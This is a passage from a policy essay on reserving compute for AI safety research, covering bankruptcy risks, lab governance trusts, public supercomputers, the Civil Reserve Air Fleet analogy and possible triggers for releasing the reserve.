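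Rejection counts as a breach, so the customer can claim damages, but it has to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. In the earlier example, a reserve had prepaid $3 million for a million GPU-hours, and the market price then rose to $10 an hour. If unsecured creditors get 20 cents on the dollar and the contract lets the reserve claim the full replacement cost of $10 million, it receives $2 million, enough to rent 200,000 hours. If the contract limits its claim to a refund of the $3 million, it receives $600,000, enough for 60,000 hours.

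The contract's protective clauses may not help if the provider becomes insolvent. Many contracts let the customer leave in that case, but bankruptcy law generally prevents the customer from using such a clause. The provider can also reject a promise to keep the service running for a transition period, because that promise is part of the same contract.

A lease of particular machines might protect the reserve better than an order for computing services. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a bankrupt company that rejects a contract doesn't take back rights it has already granted. Justice Kagan gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the contract, the firm can keep the photocopier for the rest of the lease, but the dealer can stop servicing it. A trust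 that leased 256 identified GPUs could argue that it can keep using them too, but unlike the law firm, it would depend on someone else for the building and electricity.

Buying the chips outright doesn't solve that problem either. In January 2023 the data-centre company Core Scientific, which was in bankruptcy, ended its contract with the crypto lender Celsius and switched off about 37,000 bitcoin-mining machines that Celsius owned. Celsius was also bankrupt and had been refusing to pay higher electricity charges. A trust in that position would have to find a new data centre with spare power before it could use its chips again.

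The cheapest protection is probably to pay as late as possible. A trust that paid every quarter would have only about $2.2 million at risk if the provider in the example failed, and could use the rest of its money elsewhere. But providers that need cash to buy the chips may insist on a large prepayment, as Nebius and IREN did with Microsoft.

### If the lab becomes insolvent

A trust should protect the reserve from the lab's creditors, since the lab no longer owns the assets. But under federal law, the people managing a company's bankruptcy can recover property it gave away in the previous two years if it was already insolvent or if the gift left it with too little capital. They don't have to show that anyone meant to cheat the creditors. State laws often extend the period to four years. Since a company gets nothing of equal value back for a gift, the dispute would mostly be about its finances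 on the day of the transfer.

After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Effective Ventures charities agreed to pay its bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation that year. If a lab went bankrupt, a compute trust that had already spent the lab's gift on GPU time could similarly owe the money back and be unable to get a refund for the compute.

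The best defence is for the lab to give early, while it is plainly solvent, and to keep a record of its finances. Anthropic could do so comfortably today. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, so its position could be very different if its revenue fell.

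If the lab pays the trust in instalments, the bankruptcy estate may also be able to take back any instalment that was already owed when the lab paid it, if the payment came within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. The period is a year if the lab controlled the trust closely enough for the trust to count as an insider. Any right the lab keeps over the trust also puts the reserve at risk. For example, if the deed returns unused money to the lab, creditors can claim that right. A challenge to the trust would also be stronger if the lab's own researchers were the main users of the compute.

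The lab's bankruptcy could also interrupt access to its models. American law lets a licensee keep using intellectual property after a bankrupt owner rejects the contract, and the protection extends to related escrow agreements. A trust with a licence and a copy of a model's weights could therefore have a good claim to keep running that version of the model. But if the trust had only bought tokens, it would need the lab's servers, which this rule doesn't require the lab to keep running.

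### Holding votes instead of assets

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to choose directors, unlike the compute trust described above. It holds a single Class T share, which La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* says has no economic rights and can't be sold. The trust therefore has no stake it could turn into money for GPUs, and the published descriptions don't give it chips or a right to compute.

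The trust's control of the board is also incomplete. It elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that La Nación expects the founders to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

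The directors the trust elects could still press for a compute reserve, and if they won a majority, the board could order management to fund it. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. It acts only by electing and removing directors. A later board could also reverse the order if the assets hadn't yet been transferred.

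Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe another limit. They say a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can use a "kill switch" to remove the trust's guardians altogether. Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks this makes the arrangement workable, because the trustees can push the company in a certain direction but will back off before investors revolt. Writing before Anthropic listed its shares, he also stressed that nobody had tested it. If he is right about the trustees, they would be least likely to insist on safety compute when it is most expensive to provide.

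Fried has reasons for wanting a limit. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes what happened after Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever had accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they decided not to renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes. Similarly, OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, then took him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

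In both cases the guardians needed the cooperation of a business they didn't run. A trustee who holds chips or a capacity contract needs less cooperation. If every employee of the lab threatened to resign over a recall, the trust would still have its GPUs. But the lab would have some leverage, because the trust would depend on it for models and the trustee would want to avoid a public fight.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, its stake in the company was worth $130 billion in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to good causes without setting a timetable. In March 2026 it promised to give away $1 billion over the next year, for purposes including health research and reducing AI's effects on jobs and mental health. It has also set up a programme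 on "AI resilience". The Foundation did not mention chips or reserved capacity in either funding commitment.

The foundation could afford a reserve. One per cent of the $25 billion would buy 62.5 million GPU-hours at $4 each, enough to run about 7,100 GPUs for a year. But the foundation would be a poor holder because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, as Gioino notes. The decision to recall the chips would rest largely with people who wanted OpenAI to succeed. The foundation could solve this by giving the money to a separate trustee.

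Anthropic's planned public benefit fund has the same weakness, because Anthropic would own the fund and the shares in it would lose most of their value if the company failed. The fund would start with 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, worth around $55 billion at the IPO price. Reuters reports that the plan needs stockholders' approval, and that the board could give the fund another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rose by half. These extra shares would help the fund keep pace with the company's growth, which OpenAI's fixed pledge couldn't do.

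| Body | Votes | Financial assets | Compute | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Three directors, and a nomination for a fourth | None | None | A large majority of Anthropic's investors |
| OpenAI Foundation | All OpenAI directors, and a safety veto | Shares worth $130 billion in October 2025 | None announced | Its own directors, with the state attorneys general |
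| Anthropic's public benefit fund (planned) | Rules not yet published | 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares | None announced | Anthropic, as its owner |
| The compute trust in the example | None | $50 million at the start | A contract for 256 GPUs | A court, or an outsider named in the deed |

### Giving up control for good

The closest published proposal for labs is a forum post, *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration*. It uses "cognitive assets" to mean the quantity and quality of AI thinking that a lab can produce over a given period, which depends on its compute and its models. The post recommends that labs pledge a significant fraction of these assets to safety research, governance and defensive technology. It suggests that labs could make the pledge credible by entrusting some of the assets to a safety-focused body.

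This would give the body compute and a good model to run on it, the two things a reserve most needs. But the post doesn't explain how the transfer would work, and a share of the tokens a lab's models will generate in 2029 is no easier to put in trust than a share of its compute. The body would have to hold something that exists now, such as a capacity contract and a signed agreement to provide tokens. The post also cites OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge as a precedent for unilateral commitments, but the pledge is less encouraging now than it must have been when the author wrote the post.

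MacAskill and Davidson's idea of irrevocably giving funds to an independent foundation is mainly for philanthropists who worry that their values will drift. The donor might later become richer, busier or fonder of a particular lab, but could not take the money back.

They expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" during the intelligence explosion for people who adapt faster than large institutions do, according to Forethought's summary. But a foundation that has to check every purchase against its constitution may be too slow to get them. For a compute reserve, the deed could fix who benefits and leave the trustee free to choose the chips, suppliers and experiments.

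A more basic problem is that an irrevocable deed may lock in a purpose that turns out to be wrong. A deed that restricted the reserve to interpretability research might look foolish if another method worked much better. Anthropic gave a similar reason for letting investors change its own trust, writing that people rarely get something like this right on the first try.

A court may not let a trustee change a badly chosen purpose. Beryl Buck, a Californian who died in 1975, left oil shares worth around $10 million for charitable work in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. After Shell bought the oil company, her gift was worth more than $250 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a judge refused. American courts can change a charity's purpose when it becomes impossible or impractical to carry out, but the judge didn't think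 the chance to do more good elsewhere was enough. A compute reserve could also become far more valuable while its original purpose became less useful.

The usual reply is to make the purpose broad and fix the class of beneficiaries. The deed could allow "research to make advanced AI systems safe" by any method, but only at universities, charities and public institutes that no AI developer controls. The trustee could then switch from supporting interpretability to supporting a technique that doesn't exist yet, without asking a judge. If the deed only set a broad purpose, a lab could stretch the meaning of safety research, as OpenAI's pledge allowed. Fixing the class of beneficiaries prevents this because the lab can't use the trust's GPUs at all.

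It may also exclude the best researchers. By crunch time, many of them could be working inside labs, with access to models that nobody else has. The deed could let them apply jointly with an eligible organisation, as long as the work ran on the trust's machines and that organisation controlled the GPU-hours. A lab might lend its staff on those terms if it wanted the results, but it would have to rent other chips for anything else.

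## What compute could governments hold for safety research?

A government can hold compute for safety research by owning or funding machines and deciding who uses them, or by keeping a standing right to use private machines in an emergency. Several governments already allocate time on machines they own or fund, though their promises to safety researchers are mostly vague. The United States has long had emergency rights to use privately owned aircraft, and in 2021 it drew up a plan for similar rights to computers.

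### Britain's public machines

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and small companies in Britain can use for free. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 Nvidia GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Running around the clock, they would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, roughly 21 times as many as the CAIS cluster. The Cambridge site started with a smaller machine, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Computer Weekly reports that a £36 million upgrade is due in spring 2026.

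Most researchers have to apply for computing time. The UK government's *AI open access call* of 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. The largest possible award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is enough to run 160 GPUs for a year. Applicants scored one another's proposals, and a partly random draw helped choose among the strong ones. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, then made the final decision with the responsible government department. AI safety was not among the call's six priority areas, which included fusion energy, medical research and quantum technology.

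In July 2025 the UK government promised to guarantee "dedicated compute access" to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on controlling them. The government didn't specify how many GPUs or hours, and the trade body techUK said the new allocation model needed more detail. A tenth of the Isambard-AI supercomputer would give the institute about twice as much compute as the Center for AI Safety's cluster. But in the same sentence, the government also promised dedicated access to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British start-ups. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* mentions awards of up to 1 million GPU-hours to these companies.

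Under the rules of the open call, the funder and the department can pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. A government could probably use this rule to move Isambard-AI to safety research at crunch time without buying new chips. But the call doesn't define an urgent requirement, so a minister could just as easily decide that developing a stronger British model was one.

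### American public programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It relies on computer time, cloud credits and software from federal agencies and companies, and has no large machine of its own. The foundation and its partners review applications from researchers. The first call for proposals included safe and trustworthy AI among its themes, but listing a theme doesn't reserve any GPU-hours for it. OpenAI also offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, which would buy at most 250,000 GPU-hours at $4 each.

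The Department of Energy has much bigger machines. A yearly competition called INCITE allocates up to 60 per cent of the time on its open-science supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories by peer review. A second programme serves the department's own priorities, and the laboratories' directors allocate the rest. None of the three sets aside a fixed share for AI safety, but the directors' portion could help in an emergency because they can allocate it without waiting for a yearly competition.

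In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The next month, in the Genesis Mission order, the president told the department to combine its computers and data into a platform for AI-driven science. If Solstice is built as announced, reserving even 5 per cent of it for safety research would provide 5,000 modern GPUs.

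California's CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, is still at the planning stage. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, provides for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The cluster's stated purposes include safe AI, but the law doesn't set its size or reserve a share for safety research.

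### How a public machine compares with a lab's

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Colossus could supply in 20 days the GPU-hours that Isambard-AI supplies in a year. The comparison is fairly direct because both clusters use GPUs from the same generation. xAI had doubled the size of Colossus by early 2025.

BABL AI's *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership* reports that Britain plans to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. This unit measures how many simple calculations a system can do per second. Isambard-AI provided nearly all of the original 21, so the target equals about 109,000 of its GPUs. If Britain succeeds, its public researchers will share about as much compute in 2030 as xAI had in one building in 2024.

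The gap in spending is just as large. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises up to £2 billion in total, including over £1 billion for the AIRR. At $1.30 to the pound, £2 billion is $2.6 billion. Anthropic reportedly spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so the full British sum would cover about six weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at that rate.

A government therefore can't expect machines like these to match the labs' compute when safety research is most urgent. Public compute could still help outside safety researchers a great deal, since they have very little now. It would mainly suit experiments on small and medium-sized models, because running the most capable models would also require a lab's permission.

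### The Alignment Project

The British government also funds safety research directly. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gives researchers money, access to compute and advice from the institute's scientists. By February 2026 the project had raised over £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities and the governments of Canada and Australia.

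The February announcement gives no figure for the compute the project provides. The institute offered up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits when it launched the project in July 2025. At $4 per GPU-hour and $1.30 to the pound, the full amount would buy about 1.6 million GPU-hours. Split equally among 60 projects, that would be about 27,000 GPU-hours each, or about three GPUs running for a year. Many alignment experiments need no more than this, and some of the funded projects are probably theoretical and need almost no compute.

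Credits are closer to money than to a capacity reservation, so they don't protect researchers against a price rise or a shortage. The project is also meant to produce research now, so it isn't saving the credits for crunch time.

The project does have two features that a reserve could copy. The institute chooses which research to fund, so a lab that contributes money can't later spend it on its next model. The project also combines contributions from several competing labs, which makes it a little easier for each to give because its rivals are giving too. A government could ask the same companies to pledge GPU-hours for a later date, but OpenAI's gift of £5.6 million is so small that it is weak evidence of how the company would respond.

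### The Edinburgh supercomputer

A public reserve also depends on governments keeping their promises. In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. Installation was due to begin in 2025. In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved the £800 million plan, along with £500 million for the AIRR. It said the Conservatives had announced the spending without funding it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

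In January 2025 the new government adopted a plan to expand public AI compute 20-fold by 2030. techUK complained in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the plan didn't mention the exascale programme. In June, ministers revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. BABL AI reports that ministers expected the new machine to be running by 2027.

The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been advertising priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and exascale programmes. The 2024 decision removed most of that compute, so the institute lost most of what it had been promised without the government having to withdraw its priority.

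Ordinary budget pressure seems to have caused the cancellation, and the same government changed its mind within a year. That is somewhat reassuring about its attitude to compute, but a safety reserve planned for 2025 would still have been unavailable when researchers needed it. Ministers find it much easier to cancel computers that have not yet been bought, and the first £300 million of the AIRR, which paid for machines already built or on order, survived.

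A law might protect a reserve better than an announcement would, but a British parliament can repeal anything an earlier one passed. A government could commit itself more firmly by giving money or chips to an independent trust, as a lab could. It would then have trouble getting them back in an emergency unrelated to AI.

### How America borrows airliners

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) lets the American military use private airliners in a crisis. Chenoweth (1993), in *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, explains that it grew out of delays in hiring aircraft at the start of the Korean War. Airlines pledge planes and crews in return for a share of the military's ordinary passenger and cargo business. They keep flying the planes for their own customers until the military calls them up. To join for international flights, an airline must pledge 40 per cent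 of its suitable fleet, with four crews for each aircraft (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

The military calls up the fleet in stages, and first did so in 1990. The table shows that year's rules and numbers, and the purpose that We Are The Mighty's *Everything you need to know about the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* gives for each stage.

| Stage | Purpose | Aircraft (cumulative) | Who could activate it | Notice |
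|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crisis | 38 | The head of the military's airlift command | 24 hours |
| II | Major war in one region | 187 | The defence secretary | 24 hours |
| III | National mobilisation | 506 | The defence secretary, after the president or Congress declared an emergency | 48 hours |

Stage I takes only a few aircraft from each airline. Chenoweth notes that this addresses the airlines' worry about losing market share to one another. AI companies have the same worry, and a call that took the same proportion of chips from each would leave their positions relative to one another roughly unchanged. But the call wouldn't apply to competitors in other countries.

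The first activation came in August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Stage II followed in January 1991. The airlines flew 5,460 missions for about $1.4 billion, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*, and moved 726,000 people and 230,000 tons of freight. According to Chenoweth, contracted airliners carried more than 60 per cent of the troops who travelled by air. She considers the operation a success, but describes a number of problems:

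- Government insurance for military flights had gaps, which complicated the first missions.
- Some airlines had no experience with hazardous cargo, and too few airports would accept it.
- Ground crews lacked up-to-date information about incoming planes, so they sometimes prepared cargo late or stacked it in the wrong shape for the aircraft.
- The planes that could carry wounded soldiers belonged only to Stage III. The military had to negotiate for them separately, and the war ended before it reached an agreement.
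- When the military looked for extra cargo planes abroad, American airlines said they would prefer a Stage II activation, but asked it to wait until after Christmas.

Most of these are failures of preparation that the military could have found earlier with a realistic exercise. The request about Christmas is different because the airlines understandably wanted to keep their planes during their most profitable weeks. A cloud company might similarly ask a government to wait until the company's biggest customer had finished a training run.

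The military activated the fleet again in 2003 for the invasion of Iraq (The War Zone, *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is*). The third activation was in August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul. The Taliban took the city on 15 August, and the last American flight left on the 30th. *Civil Reserve Air Fleet Activated to Help with Kabul Evacuations* (Everstine, 2021) reports that the defence secretary activated Stage I, with 18 aircraft, on the 22nd. The planes carried evacuees onward from bases in other countries. They were supposed to be ready within a day or so of a call, but he called them when the airlift was about half over. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the military's transport command later questioned whether the programme needed an overhaul.

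The airlines' willingness to take part also depends on how much peacetime business they get. The pledged fleet shrank from 506 aircraft in 1990 to 476 by July 1993, after the activation had reminded airlines of the cost of membership and while the military was cutting its peacetime flying. Still, the programme had lasted nearly four decades before anyone used it. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, it long produced little besides agreements and planning documents. The yearly contracts gave the airlines a reason to stay in during that time.

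### America's plan for a computing reserve

In March 2020, American agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium within about a week to lend supercomputers to researchers studying COVID-19. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that the consortium grew to 43 members and supported over 100 projects. The consortium also used staff and machines that other scientists needed, which delayed their projects.

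The council proposed a permanent version and compared it to CRAF. A small office would recruit computer owners, sign agreements with them in advance, define the events that could activate the reserve and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, but most of the total cost would be for extra computers. The council estimated that agencies would need 20 per cent more capacity than they normally use.

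One option is for the government to pay a public computing centre to add capacity, which the centre would use in normal years, in return for a much larger share of the whole machine in an emergency. Suppose a centre is buying 10,000 GPUs. The government pays for another 2,000, and the centre agrees to release 6,000 for up to six months in an emergency. (The 6,000 and the six months are invented.) If one six-month emergency occurs in five years, ordinary users have 2,000 extra GPUs for four and a half years, a gain of 9,000 GPU-years, and 4,000 fewer than planned for half a year, a loss of 2,000 GPU-years. Their net gain is 7,000 GPU-years, and the government can use three GPUs in an emergency for each one it paid for.

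This looks like good value for a safety reserve, provided the centre would have bought the first 10,000 GPUs anyway. The main drawback is that ordinary users may badly need their machines during the same six months, and many of them might already be doing safety research.

The plan has moved slowly. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, met to discuss how the reserve would respond to a gas leak and a volcanic eruption. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the reserve as "not yet an operational entity", although it had a pilot office. The participants hadn't settled how serious a crisis should be to justify activating the reserve. They thought that agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting legal permission to share their machines could take months, even during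 a crisis, and might require a new law.

A delay of months would use up much of crunch time, so a government would have to obtain these permissions beforehand. It would also have to add AI to the list of emergencies. The council's plan covers pandemics, hurricanes, chemical spills and space missions in trouble, but doesn't discuss a dangerous advance in AI. Its rules would let the office request activation for a crisis nobody had planned for, which might be enough if the overseers were persuaded in time.

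### What a compute version of CRAF would need

The council's plan relies heavily on public machines, but most of the best chips are in private data centres. A government that wanted those chips for safety research could adapt the airlines' arrangement as follows.

| | Airlines | Cloud companies and labs |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Named aircraft, with four crews each | GPUs of a named class, with power, networking and support staff |
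| Reward in normal times | Military passengers and cargo | Government cloud contracts, or better access to sites with power |
| Payment when called | A rate agreed in advance | A price per GPU-hour agreed in advance |
| Notice | 24 to 72 hours | Minutes for jobs that can stop and resume, a few days for the rest |
| Exercises | Some flights in military exercises | A yearly test with real researchers and real experiments |
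| Displaced customers | The airline looks after them | A right to interrupt them, written into their contracts, with a refund and a later slot |

Access to data-centre sites could be an attractive reward for pledging GPUs, because power is scarce. Chenoweth describes a similar idea to let airlines in CRAF use military airfields when civilian ones were full. In a July 2025 statement to Parliament, a UK minister promised AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants to speed up data-centre building. The government could require companies that build there to pledge some of their GPUs.

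The reward also has to be large enough to cover the company's expected loss. Suppose a company pledges 10,000 GPUs at $4 an hour each, and the market price at crunch time is $10. A six-month call would take 43.8 million GPU-hours and cost the company about $263 million in lost income. If the company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a call each year, its expected cost is about $13 million a year, and it will join for any reward above that.

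When the government calls for the chips, the company can save $263 million by refusing. If the only punishment is expulsion, it loses $13 million a year, so the punishment would take 20 years to outweigh the gain. A payment that is fair in advance is therefore far too small to make the company keep its pledge. This is the same time inconsistency problem that the lab has. The contract would need a large penalty, or the government would need legal power to take the chips, which raises other questions.

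CRAF's good record is weak evidence on this point, because its first test came during the Gulf War, when some airlines had planes to spare and were glad of the work. Chenoweth mentions a worldwide slump in air travel at the time. AI companies would probably have no chips to spare at crunch time.

If the government took 10,000 GPUs from a cloud company, the labs that had been using them could outbid universities, start-ups and other smaller customers for the rest. Those customers might then lose more compute than the labs did. A rule that interrupted the largest training runs first would prevent some of these losses, and would also slow capability research for a while. Hospitals and emergency services should be exempt. The American government already makes a similar distinction with aircraft, and can use planes outside CRAF to keep vital parts of the economy running.

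The notice period covers only the machines, but researchers also need accounts, data, working software and permission to run the best models. The COVID-19 consortium found that getting researchers started took substantial time and effort. It also supported only work that the researchers could publish, whereas safety researchers may need to test whether a model can help build a weapon and keep the results secret. Cloud companies would want to know who would pay if an experiment on a dangerous model went wrong in their data centre, just as the airlines wanted to know who would pay if a military flight crashed. A yearly exercise could uncover many of these problems, but only if safety researchers tried to run real experiments. The 2024 meeting was a discussion, and no private computing company took part.

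### If a government ran the AI project itself

Some people expect the American government to take over development of the most advanced AI. The government would then control the chips directly and wouldn't need to borrow them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. It proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block the training of larger models.

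She also wants the project to plan early for automated research. Its safety teams would list the research they intend to do with AI systems and the experiments it requires. They would also limit the systems' authority and how far the systems may speed up AI development. The board would have to approve the plan. This would prepare researchers to use a large block of compute at crunch time, which OpenAI's pledge did not do. But the proposal doesn't reserve any of the project's compute for that research.

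A single national project would remove one reason to divert the safety budget, because American labs would no longer be racing each other. Hastings-Woodhouse expects it to create another, because the project would probably aim to reach very capable AI before China. A project leader who believed that China was close behind would have much the same reason to divert the budget as the chief executive of a lab. The board could make this harder by, for example, approving a larger training run only after the safety teams had spent a stated number of GPU-hours studying the current model.

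## Who could release the reserve, and who could take it?

Whoever releases a compute reserve will have to recognise crunch time while it is happening, when people disagree about the evidence and several powerful parties want the same chips. A trigger that nobody can manipulate, such as a date, will probably release the compute at the wrong time. Better-timed triggers rely on measurements or judgements that a lab or a government can influence. Several keyholders can protect a reserve from a lab, but not from a government that sends its orders directly to the data centre.

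### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed date is the hardest trigger to manipulate, because nobody can dispute whether 1 January 2029 has arrived. But it fails if crunch time comes in another year. If crunch time has a 5 per cent chance of beginning in each quarter, given that it hasn't already begun, there is only an 18.5 per cent chance that it begins in even the most likely year. A lab that knows the date can also plan around it, for example by finishing a risky training run the month before. A date works better as a backstop. For example, the reserve could go to researchers at the end of 2031 if nobody has released it by then.

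A capability threshold releases the compute when a model passes some test. The lab usually runs the test or controls access to the model, so it can influence the result. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the company's safety policy, said at the time that the old commitments had created pressure to underplay models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. A lab that would lose chips when a model passed the test would feel the same pressure, while researchers hoping to receive the chips would want the model to pass early.

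Outsiders can do some of the measuring. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is close to how Cotra describes the start of crunch time. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to collect this data, and a lab could withdraw permission shortly before the threshold is reached.

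A government can declare an emergency based on secret evidence, which a public test could not use, and a lab can influence the decision only by lobbying. But ministers may delay an announcement that would frighten voters and investors. The United States called up civilian airliners for the Kabul evacuation only when the airlift was about half over, though the emergency was obvious. A declaration might also give the government the legal power to take the reserve.

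Letting a named keyholder release the reserve is the most flexible trigger, because that person can respond to evidence nobody foresaw when the lawyers wrote the deed. It also depends most on one person's character. A lab could try to sway the keyholder with a job offer, the threat of a lawsuit or a reassuring briefing. Even an honest keyholder might hesitate for months, afraid of wasting the reserve on a false alarm.

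### The waiting periods as triggers

In November 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules for slowing AI development that could also be used to trigger the release of reserved compute. Neither company wrote its proposal for that purpose, so this use is an inference.

Amodei wants the law to set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Mathur reports that staff may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company clears it for internal use.

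A reserve could open at the start of each wait. If Anthropic agreed, outside researchers would get the new model for two weeks while nobody was using it for capability research. A cluster of 256 GPUs would give them about 86,000 GPU-hours in that time. If Anthropic took ten days to clear the model, though, they would have only four days left to use it.

Amodei recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. The same cluster would supply 369,000 to 553,000 GPU-hours in that time, and researchers would have time to run an experiment, study the results and run another. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

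Anthropic can easily manipulate the 14-day version because it decides when training has finished and whether a model advances the frontier. Tech Trenches adds that the company decides which work counts as exempt safety work rather than capability work. Under the legal version, a lab could split one big advance into several smaller models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. An agency could stop this by comparing each new model with the best one from a year earlier.

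Both waits would begin after every new model that is good enough, so neither identifies crunch time. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November 2026, 48 days apart. If both models had been good enough, their 60-day waits would have overlapped and the reserve would have stayed open throughout. That might suit a reserve that supplies GPU time continuously, but it would quickly use up a cash fund.

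The waits could also change. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors. Amodei himself explains that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

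### Pachocki's thresholds

The proposal in Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* could supply a measured threshold. Pachocki asks developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the essay's main paragraph in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

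Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text that it hasn't seen before. Pachocki reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = the average of −log(p) over all the tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction. The table shows the scores that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports for him, and the typical value of p that each implies if he uses natural logarithms.

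| Log-perplexity | Typical p | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, which he can't yet name |

A reserve could release its compute when any lab trained a model that scored below, say, 0.72, just before a shared limit of 0.70. Researchers would then use the compute to develop whatever the milestone required. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A lab that had to stop at 0.70 until this work succeeded would have a commercial reason to want the research done, so it would be much less tempted than usual to take the chips. But it would also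 have a strong reason to declare success too early. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average score per token. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 1,040. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,600 scores 0.65 and sets off the trigger. Several OpenAI researchers replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that this was easy to adjust. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this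 difference, though the labs would still have to agree on the text.

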